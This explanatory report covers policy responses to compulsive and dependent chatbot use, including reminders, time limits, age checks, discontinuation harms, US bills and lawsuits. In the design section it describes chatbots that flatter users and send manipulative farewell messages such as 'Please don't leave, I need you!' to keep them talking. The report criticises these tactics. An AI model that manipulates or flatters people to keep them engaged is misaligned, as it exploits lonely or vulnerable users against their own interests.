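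Many proposed laws also require regular notices that the chatbot is not human. These could help someone who has begun to believe it is, but many people who struggle to stop already know it isn't. One Reddit user who was too used to the chatbot to stop wrote, "The hardest part is knowing it isn't real." Shen and colleagues suggest that people may feel distressed when they confront how much easier intimacy is with a chatbot than in their offline relationships. A notice every half hour could therefore upset a lonely person without helping them leave. In three entries, people valued the chatbot because they couldn't hurt it, so the notice would only confirm what attracted them.

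A time limit goes further than a reminder because it ends the session. But a limit can become a target, as it did for the developers who kept prompting because they hadn't used up their allowance. A limit also does little if another chatbot is available, as it is for the Swedish woman, who already uses two.

Age restrictions remove access altogether, or remove the features most likely to create attachment. JCOTS lists several that companies have introduced voluntarily:

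- Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors in 2025.
- OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour and gives those it thinks are under 18 a restricted version of ChatGPT.
- Google stops its chatbot from acting as a companion to minors and periodically reminds them that it isn't human.
- Meta announced settings that let parents turn off chats with AI characters.

Companies provide little information about how well such safeguards work, and users can get around many age checks. Rules that covered only companion apps would also miss much of teenagers' AI use. In a British survey of teenagers who use AI companions, ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%.

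### Changing what the chatbot says and does

Making a chatbot less flattering reduces the reward itself, and people in the Oxford trial were less attached to the more formal models. But in another experiment, more than half of the people given a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose users to a competitor, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all companies.

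Changing farewell messages can help people leave once they have decided to. In the farewell experiment described earlier, people left about 80 seconds sooner after a neutral goodbye than after a hook, but the experiment didn't test whether they would come back less often.

Turning off notifications should help people who open the app because their phone buzzed, but do little for those who open it because they feel lonely.

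Some platforms add rewards such as daily login streaks, points, or clothes for an AI character. JCOTS groups these with the unpredictability of the model's own replies as "intermittent rewards". But a company can easily remove a daily prize, whereas varied replies are part of how chatbots work and often part of what makes them useful. Streaks also bring people back because they will lose something if they miss a day, not because the reward is unpredictable.

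### When a chatbot suddenly disappears

Restrictions can also harm people who depend on a service. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* uses that term for the distress, grief or anxiety that may follow when an AI mental health service ends or gets much worse. This can happen even if the app still works. After a safety update, a familiar character may respond so differently that the user feels it has gone. The paper calls this "zombie AI".

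The paper cites a study of Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot, in which depression improved over two weeks but returned in some users after the programme stopped abruptly. These users may have missed the support, or two weeks of help may not have had a lasting effect.

Human therapists usually plan the end of treatment with their clients. In one interview study, clients felt more prepared when both sides had agreed to stop, and more disappointed and worried when the counsellor had decided alone. AI-DICE recommends that AI services do something similar:

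- Give notice and reduce access gradually, where possible.
- Explain why the service is ending, review the user's progress, and help them plan how to cope.
- Offer more support to people at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts.
- Direct people to affordable alternatives, especially where there are few clinicians.

These proposals are untested, and they can conflict with safety. If a chatbot is encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, tapering its use over a month would be a mistake. But a company that removes romantic roleplay for adults usually has time to warn them.

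### What American laws require

In the first seven months of 2026, US states considered almost 100 chatbot bills, and 16 became law. JCOTS describes the following laws and bills as they stood in August.

| Law or bill | Who or what it covers | Main rules relevant to compulsive use or dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion rules | Operators of AI companions | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Passed in 2025 |
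| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, with exemptions such as video games | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content; for minors, not-human notices and a break reminder every three hours | Passed in 2025 |
| Virginia's HB 635 | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state | A not-human notice every 30 minutes; no companions for minors if they can cause certain harms | Under study |
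| Virginia's SB 796 | Operators with at least 500,000 monthly users | A not-human notice every 30 minutes; systems to detect and reduce emotional dependence | Under study |
| Federal GUARD Act | AI chatbots and companions | Age checks for companions, and a ban on minors using them | Introduced |
| Federal SAFE BOTs Act | Chatbots that minors use | A break reminder after three hours; a four-year study of minors' mental health | Introduced |
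| Federal KIDS Act | Many online services, including chatbots | For minors who use chatbots, a break reminder after three hours | Passed by the House |

Much of this legislation responds to suicides and sexual content rather than to people losing control over their use. New York's rules, as JCOTS summarises them, could prevent a death without reducing the time people spend using these tools. Several states have modelled proposals on California's law, and common provisions include limits on unpredictable reward systems for minors.

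Virginia's SB 796 addresses dependence most directly, but companies would find it difficult to comply with. Counts of hours and messages don't distinguish a dependent user from someone who works with the chatbot all day. To tell them apart, a company would have to analyse private conversations for signs of distress. If it made a mistake, it could face penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

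Most of these rules would do little for adults who compulsively use AI for work. State proposals commonly exempt companies' internal productivity tools, and the break reminders in the table are only for minors, so a developer who can't stop prompting a coding agent would probably never see one.

### Regulating design or content

JCOTS recommends focusing on design rules, which govern how a chatbot must work, rather than content rules, which prohibit outputs such as encouragement to self-harm. A design rule might require that leaving a chatbot be as easy as staying. JCOTS also recommends applying the rules to all chatbots, because people form attachments to general chatbots as well as to companion chatbots.

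Design rules fit compulsive use better than content rules do, because a person can lose a night's sleep to a conversation in which every reply is harmless. JCOTS proposes an easy way to exit, a summary of use after each session, and a default model with limited flattery and no romance.

A chatbot's design, though, often consists of words, including messages meant to keep users from leaving, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" A rule against such messages might raise free-speech objections. Lawyers are still debating whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and whether users have a right to receive it. Rules on streaks, notifications and account deletion would probably be easier to defend, because they don't depend on what the chatbot says.

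### Lawsuits over chatbots and social media

Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", according to JCOTS. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it misled consumers into believing ChatGPT had clinical expertise.

Both suits allege false impressions of medical expertise. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed in January, is more relevant to compulsive use because it alleges that the company used addictive design to hook minors.

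Two recent social media cases partly resemble the states' chatbot claims. In California, Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design, which is similar to Kentucky's claim. In New Mexico, a $375 million verdict against Meta was for misleading the public about safety, which is closer to Florida's claim against OpenAI. Neither outcome settles a chatbot case, because the states would still have to prove their claims about a different product. A chatbot company could also argue that its replies are protected speech, unlike an endless feed or autoplay.

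### Protection, choice and useful support

JCOTS accepts that the evidence on chatbots is immature and that its proposed solutions are untested. It argues for acting anyway, because severe harm to individuals has been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products, and because voluntary promises by social media companies mostly failed. It also wants companies to report incidents and the state to review any law after a year, so that lawmakers can correct their mistakes.

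The case for caution in restricting these features is that they also help some people, and a complete ban would remove those benefits along with the risks. Follow-up questions can prolong a session, but they can also teach someone how to use the tool. A warm reply may encourage dependence in one person and help another reflect on a problem they have told nobody about. In Common Sense Media's survey, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had used social skills in real life that they had practised with AI.

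JCOTS's compromise is to make the restrictive version the default and let adults turn on features such as romance and follow-up questions. This protects people who never wanted those features. It is less helpful to people who are already struggling, because those who reinstall an app after deleting it will also turn the features on.

Letting users set their own limits could help. The engineer who sprints out of the room each night to avoid another coding session has already decided when he wants to stop. If he could tell the agent at noon to lock him out from 11 p.m. until morning, with no way to undo it that night, the company would be enforcing his decision rather than its own. Other users could still work as late as they liked. A company could easily test this lock by offering it to a random half of the people who ask for help and comparing how late the two groups work, including in other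 tools.
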